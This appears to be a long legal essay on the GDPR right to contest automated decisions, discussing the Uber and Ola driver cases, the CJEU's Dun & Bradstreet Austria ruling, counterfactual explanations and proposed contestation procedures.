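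Whether a reviewer is competent depends on the kind of fraud. Checking whether a driver used software to manipulate the app requires technical knowledge, while checking for a pointless detour requires an understanding of local traffic. A reviewer who covers several countries may have the technical knowledge but not understand the local traffic.

Uber's procedure was weakest in considering the relevant data. An accusation of fraud depends partly on what the driver intended, which trip records show poorly. WP251 does not expressly require an interview before every decision, but without asking the driver, the reviewers were likely to miss evidence that could have disproved the accusation.

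The Dutch data protection authority has since taken up the same points. In March 2025 it began a consultation on meaningful human intervention. PPC Land reports that its draft said human assessors must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use that power when warranted. This addition is useful but hard to check from outside. Experiments on human reviewers have found that a reviewer can meet every formal condition and still defer to the software.

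The test also limits the right to contest in an awkward way. WP251 sets a similar standard for the review that a person can demand under Article 22(3) after an automated decision. A company that meets the standard before the decision therefore owes no such review afterwards. If two competent employees carefully examined a driver's case, the driver has no right under that article to another review, even if both employees were wrong.

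### What the drivers learned

The drivers in the three main cases had asked for information, so the appeal court could order disclosure but could not give them their jobs back. It granted most of their requests and rejected those of one driver. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

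Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. The court replied that they could protect those secrets by disclosing only part of the information, and that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate. So the drivers had a right to learn which factors mattered, but not necessarily to get enough information to recalculate a fraud score themselves.

The court also limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that reading, because software can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes, and notes that Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. The objection is serious because drivers need to know how a system works to show that the human review was meaningless, but the court's reading entitles them to that knowledge only if the review was meaningless.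 The appeal court reduced this problem by requiring the company to prove that its review was meaningful, but this helps only drivers who go to court.

In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal judgment ordering it to provide the information. The court ordered €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. Eurofound describes the dispute as concerning two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, called Uber's refusal "highly objectionable" in a statement published by the ADCU.

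Uber answered that its trust and safety staff had reviewed the accounts when its systems flagged them, and that the court had confirmed that human teams were involved. This hardly answered the appeal court's main criticism, which was that it had found no proof that the reviewers could change the result. The court had not doubted that Uber employed reviewers.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and for not telling drivers enough about those decisions. Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated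 in the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". On those findings, the authority did not have to decide how good a human review must be, which made its task easier than the appeal court's.

Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). DutchNews.nl (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which Uber said it no longer deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. Uber also said its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions.

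Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers lost income during temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber may still persuade a court that a short suspension has too little effect to count under Article 22, though the effect is probably significant for a driver who pays for a car by the week.

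### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU has since adopted rules specifically for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, in the Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831). Its rules on automated management protect self-employed drivers as well as employees, so drivers do not first have to establish that they are employees.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. A platform therefore cannot rely on the GDPR's exception for contracts to leave such a decision to software.

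Platforms must also give written reasons for such a decision no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority, and can ask the platform to review it. The platform must then send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

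These rights apply to decisions that software has "taken or supported". Under that wording, the four Uber drivers would not have had to prove that the two reviewers' work was meaningless before demanding reasons and a review. They could have accepted that humans made the decision and argued that it was wrong.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough staff to oversee automated decisions, give them the power to override the software, and protect them from dismissal or other penalties for using that power. Authority is one of WP251's criteria for a reviewer, and this protection makes it easier for reviewers to exercise it. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their systems affect working conditions and equal treatment, with workers' representatives taking part.

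Still, requiring a human to make the decision does not guarantee that the human thinks about it. A platform could give one employee hundreds of recommended suspensions to approve each day. Courts would then have to ask again whether the involvement was real, and could sensibly start with the Amsterdam appeal judgment. The written reasons should help, because a reviewer who has to explain a suspension to the driver has a motive to read the file.

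Few workers can use the new rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*) points to Lithuania as the fourth. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

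Until Germany passes a law implementing the EU's Platform Work Directive, a driver in Berlin cannot rely on its two-week deadline against Uber and has only the GDPR. The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. The UK drivers who brought the Amsterdam cases will not benefit, because the Platform Work Directive covers only work performed in the EU.

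### One driver against a platform

All of these rights may seem useless to an individual worker. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system decides about them, as PPC Land reports. A suspended driver has also just lost the income that could pay a lawyer. In the Amsterdam cases, two years passed between the first judgments and the appeal, and Uber then failed to hand over the information on time.

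The ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers' court cases. The fine against Uber arose from a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, brought for more than 170 drivers. Article 80 of the GDPR allows people to authorise a non-profit body to act for them. This spreads the cost and makes it harder for a company to settle quietly with a single complainant.

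Workers can also learn more by combining their data. One driver's records show only that driver's rides and pay, but records from many drivers can show whether a change to the software lowered pay across the platform. A foundation linked to this approach has sued Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries, arguing that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22.

WIE International's summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, relies on trip data that the foundation obtained through access requests. The consultancy Oxera analysed the data and estimated that 48% of drivers in the Dutch sample earned less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK sample, 66.7% had lost income, on average £5,337 a year. These preliminary figures come from experts the foundation hired, and the court has not tested them. By the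 same estimate, about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose out, so the foundation will have to show that Uber's software caused the losses, rather than worse luck or working at quieter times.

A court in Bologna had already shown in 2020 how a collective case can expose a fault in a system. It ruled that Deliveroo had unlawfully discriminated against riders because its software reduced their access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A rider contesting one lost shift might have got that shift back, but the riders who went on strike needed Deliveroo to change the rule.

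*A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, by Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, goes further and interprets Article 22 itself as a right to social dialogue, in the tradition of the works councils that gave European employees a say in how factories ran. The paper emphasises that a platform cannot use its terms of service to make workers give up the right to contest. The historical comparison is attractive, but the text of Article 22 gives rights to a "data subject" and does not oblige a company to negotiate with anyone. The Platform Work Directive comes closer to the paper's idea, because it requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about automated systems.

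Individual challenges are still useful alongside collective action. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and almost half of those were later cleared. The survey comes from outside the EU and relies on self-reports, but it suggests that many deactivations are mistakes about individual workers, which a competent reviewer could correct in days without waiting for a class action.

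Both kinds of challenge depend on access to data, and the European Commission has proposed limiting that access. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described by Turki, the proposal could make it easier for employers to resist a request by arguing that the worker is really gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A platform could readily make that argument against drivers who pool their records to sue it.

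## What a person must be told, in the Dun and Bradstreet Austria case

On 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the CJEU explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". The case concerned an Austrian credit score used in deciding on a cheap mobile phone contract. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not yet have this explanation when it decided how much Uber and Ola had to tell their drivers.

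### A refusal over €10 a month

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer known as CK wanted to take out or extend a phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough.

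The agency had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score did not fit the refusal. It indicated very good credit standing, yet the agency's assessment had led the operator to doubt that she could pay €10 a month. CK could not tell from this reply whether the agency held wrong data about her, had used a different calculation for the operator or had sent her a misleading answer.

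Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had breached Article 15, because it had neither provided meaningful information nor properly justified withholding it. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had already complied. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose.

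The expert's list included the data that went into the score (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether Article 15 required this much disclosure, and what should happen if the information contained trade secrets or other people's data.

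### What the Court required

The CJEU held that a controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let the person understand which of their data the software used. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person should also understand how the software used that data.

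The words "actually applied" matter because an accurate leaflet about credit scoring in general might not describe the calculation that led the operator to refuse CK. If the agency had failed to send CK the profile it gave the operator, she could demand that profile under the ordinary right of access to personal data. The agency also had to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why the result differed from the score it sent her.

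A controller does not meet the duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because the Court found neither concise and intelligible enough. An applicant who receives a page of weights from a bank would have to find their own value for each factor and redo the calculation to learn what caused the refusal. Nobody could do this by hand for a large machine learning model. The controller must still give an explanation, however complex its software is.

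So the formula on the expert's list would not have been a sufficient answer by itself. The CJEU did not forbid controllers to disclose a formula, which some people might want to show to their own expert. But it quoted the regulators' guidelines, under which a controller does not necessarily have to reveal the full algorithm. It suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept information about how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

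The Court based these requirements on the information's main purpose after a solely automated decision, which is to enable the person to exercise the Article 22(3) rights to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Those rights would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for a decision before challenging it. An entirely accurate explanation can therefore be inadequate if it gives the person nothing to dispute.

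The same reasoning may work against people who only want to check a score. If explanations mainly serve to help people contest decisions, someone who has not yet been subject to a decision has a weaker claim to an explanation. This fits the October 2026 ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on SCHUFA scores.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. She can check her own data through the right of access, but the CJEU gave her no automatic right to the list of other people's scores, which the expert had proposed disclosing. An agency that sends a false explanation breaches Article 15, since it has not described what it actually applied, but the person will usually need a regulator or a court to find out that the explanation is false.

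### Who decides what is a trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit agency's formula can easily meet these conditions. Austrian law excluded, as a rule, any right of access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests on both sides must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

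A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must now give the information to the competent data protection authority or court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It might, for instance, let an agency keep its exact weights secret but order it to tell CK roughly how much her age and address had lowered her score. The Amsterdam appeal court had reached a similar compromise when it ordered Uber and Ola to disclose part of the information.

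The main gain for the person is that the agency no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. Dun & Bradstreet had relied on that claim since the authority's first order. But the Court did not explain how a controller should submit the information before anyone has complained. It also did not list the rights of a person who has to argue about a document that only the other side and the judge have read, although the Vienna court had asked about this. It did say that a national court may order as much disclosure as the right to an effective remedy requires.

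### The dispute over a right to explanation

The judgment also largely ended an academic dispute that began before the GDPR took effect. In 2016 the computer scientists Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, finding only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general.

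Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that the right to contest does not change this conclusion, because the GDPR does not make an explanation a precondition of contesting. No provision connects the right to contest with the explanation mentioned in Recital 71. Articles 13 to 15 refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3. An earlier draft would have referred to the whole article, so they inferred that the lawmakers left out paragraph 3 on purpose. Their argument was also supported by the regulators' guidelines at the time, under which Article 15 covered the expected consequences of processing and not the reasons for a particular decision.

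Wachter and colleagues accepted that an explanation can help, depending on how a challenge is handled. If the software decides again, or an employee relies on its output, the person needs to know which data or inferences to dispute. They thought the original reasons would make no practical difference if an employee ignored the software and decided afresh. That seems too pessimistic, because an applicant who knows that the bank worried about arrears can bring proof that the arrears belong to someone else, and the employee will probably worry about the same entry.

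Selbst and Powles had already replied to the earlier paper written with Floridi in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 amount to a right to explanation "whether one uses the phrase or not". In their view, information is meaningful if a person without technical training can use it, for example to contest a decision or recognise that they have a discrimination claim. They wanted this test to stay flexible because a rigid list of required contents could rule out useful systems that a company can explain in some other way.

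They also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understands the model and knows their own data can work out their own result. This is logically correct but of limited help to an ordinary applicant, because companies do not send out complete explanations of their models, and a short general summary will rarely be enough to reconstruct one refusal.

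The CJEU sided with Selbst and Powles on the central question, holding that Article 15 gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Like them, it compared the translations of "meaningful" and treated their different senses, such as useful and intelligible, as complementary. Because the Court found the right in Article 15 and used Recital 71 only to interpret it, a company can no longer justify withholding an explanation by objecting that recitals are not binding.

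Wachter and colleagues were still right that a person may contest a decision without having received an explanation, and the judgment does not make such a challenge invalid. The Court also agreed with them that an explanation need not reveal a model's inner workings. But the judgment contradicts their claim that controllers need not tailor the information to the needs of someone contesting a decision.

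The right is still limited to solely automated decisions with serious effects, although Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems.

### A counterfactual explanation with numbers

The "variation" that the Court mentioned closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Such an explanation states which facts led to a result and what changes to them would have altered it, with everything else staying the same. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan because of an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000.

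Suppose that the bank from the earlier example scores applicants with this simple invented formula:

score = 400 + (5 × income) − (10 × debt) − (60 × unpaid bills)

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 420. The applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €12,000 and has one unpaid bill on record. Her score is 400 + 150 − 120 − 60 = 370, so the bank refuses the loan. Several different changes would have given her the 50 points she lacked.

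| Change | Income | Debt | Unpaid bills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €30,000 | €12,000 | 1 | 370 (refused) |
| Higher income | €40,000 | €12,000 | 1 | 420 (approved) |
| Lower debt | €30,000 | €7,000 | 1 | 420 (approved) |
| A little of both | €34,000 | €9,000 | 1 | 420 (approved) |
| No unpaid bill | €30,000 | €12,000 | 0 | 430 (approved) |

Ideally, a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would have reversed the result. But there is no obvious way to tell whether €5,000 less debt is a smaller change than €10,000 more income. Wachter and colleagues don't prescribe a way to measure this, and recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the recipients could realistically change.

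The last row of the table is by far the most useful for contesting the refusal. If the unpaid bill belongs to her former flatmate, the applicant can tell the bank so and ask it to decide again, without earning more or repaying anything. Without this row, she would have to search everything the bank holds about her, possibly tens of thousands of items, and guess which mattered. The stated facts can also expose a mistake. If the bank writes that it refused her because she earns €30,000, but she earns €42,000, she knows what to correct.

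If the bank sent her only the income row, its answer would also be true, but she would conclude that she needs a better job and might never learn about the unpaid bill. That answer should fail the Court's test because it does not help her contest a decision based on someone else's debt. The bank may not know that the bill is not hers, so it cannot pick out the one row she needs. It would do better to give at least one counterfactual for each factor that weighed heavily against her.

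Counterfactuals are much worse at exposing an unlawful factor. Suppose the formula starts men at 450 points and women at 400. Every row in the table is still correct for this applicant, but a man with the same income, debt and unpaid bill would score 420 and get the loan. The bank could reveal this by adding a row in which only her sex changes, though it has little reason to volunteer one.

Even that row would not reveal sex discrimination if the software did not record sex but penalised part-time work, which more women than men do. To detect this, someone has to compare the results of many applicants. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for fairness or racial bias.

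Providing counterfactuals reveals less than publishing the bank's formula, which makes trade secrets easier to protect. But the applicant can still see from the table that €5,000 of debt counts as much as €10,000 of income, and with enough rows she could work out the rest of this formula. Wachter and colleagues therefore assume a reasonable limit on how many counterfactuals a company has to provide.

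The bank must also calculate the rows with the model it used on the day of the refusal. It can do this at the time or keep a copy of the model for later. If it changes its formula and uses the new one to answer the applicant, it will not have described the procedure it applied to her. Because the table describes only the earlier model, it doesn't guarantee the result of a future application. She might repay €5,000, apply again after six months and be assessed under a stricter formula, unless the bank had agreed by contract to honour its explanation for a certain period.

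### Legal experts try out the explanations

Software can generate explanations of this kind automatically. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in data protection law whether these explanations would satisfy the GDPR. They approached about thirty, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

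The experts had to imagine themselves as the in-house legal consultant of a bank that refuses loans automatically. The researchers trained a model on a German credit dataset, and it classified about 81.5% of test cases correctly. They showed each expert one refusal in which the model had rightly predicted a high risk and another in which it had been wrong, and explained both with established methods:

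- SHAP measures how much each factor pushed the result up or down. Every expert saw a chart for the model as a whole, and most also saw one for the individual customer.
- DiCE produces counterfactual examples, much like the rows in the table above.
- LORE states a rule that led to the refusal and a contrasting rule that would have led to approval.

Most experts found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for exercising the customer's rights. They rated the SHAP chart of the whole model worst because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. The experts split evenly over whether a customer could use the individual SHAP charts to contest the refusal. One expert said customers could contest the decision even without understanding the explanation, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had argued.

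The experts rated the counterfactuals somewhat better. A small majority thought that DiCE would let customers contest the decision, and one noted that customers could check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. But the experts thought the same explanations inadequate for judging whether the refusal was lawful and fair. The invented formula above would also help a customer check the data and contest the decision, but it would not be enough to judge whether the refusal was lawful and fair.

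Whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer made no noticeable difference to the experts, who wanted to know how it worked in either case. This makes sense, because a customer asking for an explanation does not yet know whether the refusal was a mistake.

These findings come from only nine experts, and only six of them saw DiCE, so one or two different answers could have reversed the majority. The experts were lawyers imagining what a bank customer would understand, and the researchers assumed that a decision must be understandable before anyone can contest it. The experts also saw charts and tables that were close to raw software output, which one of them called "a very good intermediate level before the final product". The study is therefore better evidence against sending customers such output than against explanations in general.

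State and colleagues recommend explaining both the model and the individual case, using charts together with plain-language text. They suggest starting with a short version and offering more detail on request. Some experts also wanted the bank to tell the customer why the refusal was lawful, as well as which factors produced it. Other scholars argue that an explanation makes a decision contestable only if the organisation also has a procedure for changing it.

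### Enforcement since the ruling

Regulators in Austria and Germany soon took up the subject. The Austrian Data Protection Authority informed the trade association for financial service providers of the judgment in a circular dated 11 March, *Mitteilung der Datenschutzbehörde* (2025), less than two weeks after the Court delivered it.

In a September decision, the Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) found that a credit agency had breached Article 22(1) by automatically calculating a customer's "RiskIndicator" and passing it on. The agency had also breached Article 14 by not giving him the information that article requires when decisions are automated. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* identifies the agency as KSV1870 and the company that turned him down as the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The privacy group noyb had brought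 the complaint in August 2024. The authority restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose information, so the customer did not have to work out which of them could explain the refusal. The Article 14 breach is significant because the duty to inform applies even if the person never asks.

A few days later, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit standing, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when they asked. Datenschutz-Notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that it replied with boilerplate. Fuchs reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures, and the company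 accepted it. He said that an organisation that uses software to make decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in a way that can be understood.

The Hamburg case resembles one from May 2023, almost two years before the CJEU's judgment, when Berlin's commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated credit card refusal (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*). Companies therefore had good reason to know about the duty to explain before 2025. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025) also treats the Dutch authority's €2.7 million fine on the credit agency Experian as comparable.

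Fines give companies a reason to prepare proper explanations before anyone asks, which should help later applicants most, but they do not reverse a refusal. The phone contract CK was refused would have cost €120 a year, and more than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment on what that ruling required the agency to tell her.

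## Proposed procedures for contesting a decision

An applicant who understands why a bank refused her still needs someone at the bank to consider her objection. Article 22(3) does not specify who must review her challenge, which objections count or what the bank must do if she is right. Article 12 adds only a general deadline, which the bank could meet with a one-sentence letter confirming the refusal. The bank has one month to tell her what it has done about her request, and up to two more if the request is complex.

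*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies contestation rights along two axes. Lawmakers can write a contestation rule, which fixes details such as notice and deadlines in advance, or a contestation standard, which grants the right and leaves the details to whoever applies it. They can also choose whether to regulate only the procedure or to add substantive grounds for a challenge. Article 22(3) is close to a pure standard, while the Platform Work Directive, with its two-week deadline for replies, is closer to a rule. A standard suits a law that covers everything from loans to job applications, but it lets a bank, for example, design the procedure for complaints against itself.

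### What it means to contest

The narrowest reading treats contesting a decision as part of human intervention. According to Sarra's *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020), the legal scholar Marco Almada holds that human intervention is the only way to deal with a challenge. A bank that refused an application would then need a competent employee with the authority to change the decision, but that employee would not necessarily have to answer the applicant's arguments. Sarra objects that the employee could check that the software had worked properly and confirm the refusal without any real exchange with the applicant.

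If contesting is instead a separate right, the text does not clearly require a human to decide the challenge, and the bank could pass the applicant's letter to a second program. Sarra argues that this leads to a paradox. The letter contains new personal data, so the second program's answer is a new automated decision, which may be lawful if the applicant consented to it. She can contest that decision too, and a third program can answer her. Only a request for human intervention ends the chain. But once a human has meaningfully taken part, the decision is no longer solely automated, and she may have lost the right to contest it.

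Sarra avoids the paradox by reading "contest" as a term of legal procedure. In Roman law, the *litis contestatio* was the point at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the dispute that the judge would decide. On this reading, a challenge opens a procedure that ends in a judgment, so the bank must hear the applicant, consider her evidence and decide impartially. If an employee merely confirms the software's result, she can still contest the decision.

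That last point closes a loophole, but it goes too far when an employee has examined everything and honestly agrees with the software, because that employee has also made a decision. A better test would be whether the employee answered the applicant's arguments.

Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, also treats the right as a guarantee of due process and the core remedy in Article 22. The information people receive under Articles 13 to 15 is a first layer of transparency. Where technical complexity or commercial secrecy makes that layer inadequate, Bayamlioğlu adds a second layer of interpretable design, institutional oversight and scrutiny of the algorithm. The earlier *On the Possibility of Normative Contestation of Automated Data-Driven Decisions* (2018) lists what a challenge requires: the input data, the norms built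 into the system, the context and implications of the decision, and the people accountable for it. A bank that treats an unpaid bill as a sign of unreliability would therefore have to disclose that rule and who chose it.

The due-process reading is the most persuasive of the three because it gives each right in paragraph 3 a separate purpose. It also fits the CJEU's view that explanations exist to make those rights effective. But Sarra bases much of the reading on one verb. A bank that judges a complaint against itself lacks a court's impartiality, and the words "on the part of the controller" point to an internal review. Sarra also thought that Article 22 omits these safeguards for decisions authorised by statute because the courts already hear such disputes. The SCHUFA judgment has since required those statutes to provide the same three rights.

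### A contract the software has to keep

In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) propose a procedure that can settle some challenges without anyone looking inside the model. They observe that an explanation describes how a result came about, whereas a person contesting the result usually wants to know whether it broke a rule. The organisation therefore writes a "compliance contract" beforehand, which sets out the rules its software must obey in a form that a computer can check.

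One example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Customers complained, and Germany's competition authority investigated. Lufthansa first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously, but the authority considered this irrelevant. The authority cleared the airline because the cheaper booking classes had sold out and the price range in each class was comparable to previous years.

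An airline that wanted to be ready for such complaints would prepare as follows:

1. Lawyers and developers list the laws and standards that apply to the system, here competition, consumer protection and non-discrimination law.
2. They turn each requirement into a concrete norm. "Comparable to previous years' prices" might become a limit of 30% above or below the average for the same class, route and day over the past five years.
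3. Developers write the norms in a formal language, so that a program can detect violations.
4. Managers, developers, testers and lawyers discuss whether the norms reflect the law, if possible together with users and regulators.
5. Once the system is running, the airline records its inputs and any relevant events, such as a class selling out, and keeps the version of the model that made each decision.

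When a customer contests a fare, a monitoring program compares the records with the norms. It needs records of the system's inputs, its outputs and the surrounding events, but not an explanation of why the model produced that price. The method therefore works even if nobody can interpret the model, and it exposes few trade secrets. If some records are missing, the airline can run the decision again under observation and may still find a violation. A system that passes control between software and staff would also need a record of which was in control at the time.

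The airline could check every fare in this way, but Aler Tubella and colleagues expect that to be slow and expensive, and suggest that checking only contested decisions may be preferable. This saves money, but if the software breaks a norm in a thousand cases and only three customers object, the airline does not check the fares of the customers who did not complain.

Most of the human judgment happens before anyone complains. Someone has to decide that 30% counts as "comparable", and that choice may determine the outcome of a later dispute, because a 10% limit could have ruled out increases that a 30% limit allows. Aler Tubella and colleagues leave open whether a person or a program should determine if the norms were broken. Under Article 22(3), the customer or loan applicant could insist that a person do this.

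### One refusal, three complaints

The made-up bank formula from the discussion of counterfactuals can serve as a test case. With debts of €12,000 and one unpaid bill, the applicant scored 370 and needed 420. Suppose the bank's compliance contract requires the software to apply this formula, leave student loans out of the debt total, and ignore sex and ethnic origin.

She might first complain that the bill belongs to a former flatmate. The monitoring program finds no violation, because the software applied the formula correctly to the data it had. The procedure still helps, because the records identify the entry and the bank can rerun the stored model without it. She then scores 430 points and gets a loan. But an employee has to decide whether her tenancy agreement and the supplier's letter prove that the bill is not hers.

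She might instead complain that €5,000 of her debt is a student loan, which the software should not have counted. The procedure handles this kind of mistake best. The program compares what the software did with what the contract required and reports a violation. Without the student loan, her debt is €7,000 and she scores exactly 420, so the bank should approve her application. The employee has little left to judge if the bank's records label student loans as such.

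Suppose instead that the data are right and the bill is hers, but it was for €15 and she overlooked it when she moved. The formula deducts 60 points for any unpaid bill, the same as for having €12,000 less income. She thinks this is absurd, and many people would agree, but the program reports that the software worked correctly. If a regulator has accepted the contract, Aler Tubella and colleagues would consider that report enough to dismiss her complaint. She is objecting to the contract itself, whose terms the bank set before she applied.

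The bank could avoid this result by adding a norm that every deduction must be proportionate, but someone would have to define "proportionate" precisely enough for a computer. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and expect their approach to work best where the regulation is clear and mainly concerns the system's own behaviour, with little dependence on the outside world. They also warn that exhaustive records may conflict with data protection, and they call for real-world trials.

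### Contestability by design

Almada proposes "contestability by design", under which developers prepare for challenges from the start instead of adding a complaints form at the end. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes this idea as both remedial and preventive. People need the information and channels to seek human intervention in a decision, and they should also be able to question the assumptions and design choices at each stage of development. Almada suggests involving a representative sample of the people concerned. A panel of borrowers might well have questioned the 60-point deduction for a forgotten €15 bill before the bank launched its software, when the applicant's objection would have been most useful.

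Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which deals with government systems, starts even earlier, with the decision whether to automate. It also recommends that people be able to present relevant factors that the designers left out. For example, if the law grants a disability benefit for "medical necessity", an applicant must be able to prove that necessity with evidence the software does not consider.

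No article of the GDPR mentions contestability by design. Sarra and others infer it from the right to contest, since a bank that kept no records and no old versions of its model could not properly review a loan refusal. That inference is sound for record-keeping, but a duty to consult borrowers is harder to derive because the right belongs to one person and arises after a decision.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* criticises the whole debate for concentrating on technical features. Drawing partly on its authors' work with developers of AI for the German police, the article argues for more attention to the organisation, including whether its culture tolerates criticism and allows outside oversight. The Uber case supports this, because the company's two-reviewer procedure was not enough to show that its reviews were meaningful.

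When organisations and members of the public have considered how contesting a decision should work, most have thought of ordinary appeals. In 2019 the Australian government consulted on eight ethical principles for AI, including contestability. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed the 65 of the 116 published submissions that mentioned contesting, appeals or redress. These came from universities, public bodies, community organisations, individuals, and companies such as Microsoft and Adobe.

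The submissions differed on whether contestability matters in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but they generally treated it as a way to protect individuals. They proposed familiar reviewers, such as the organisation's own staff, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. The organisation can reverse its own decision most easily, but an outside reviewer is more independent, and Adobe pointed out that internal reviews could burden small businesses. The suggested remedies were a new decision, compensation or a reversal of the decision's effects. Several submissions also called for people to be able to challenge the training data, the decision rules and discrimination against groups, which would cover the applicant's third complaint.

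Only a few submissions considered building a way to contest decisions into the system itself. Lyons and colleagues suspect that people relied on procedures they already knew, and doubt that procedures designed for human errors will suit opaque software that makes decisions at scale. They also question the widespread demand for human reviewers. The National Australia Bank had warned that human reviewers can be biased and inconsistent, and two employees might reach different conclusions about the same €15 bill.

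Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent the public. Most submissions came from academia and business, and the people most exposed to automated decisions were poorly represented. The study is useful for the range of options it collects, but not for estimating how popular each one is.

### Evidence that should reverse a decision

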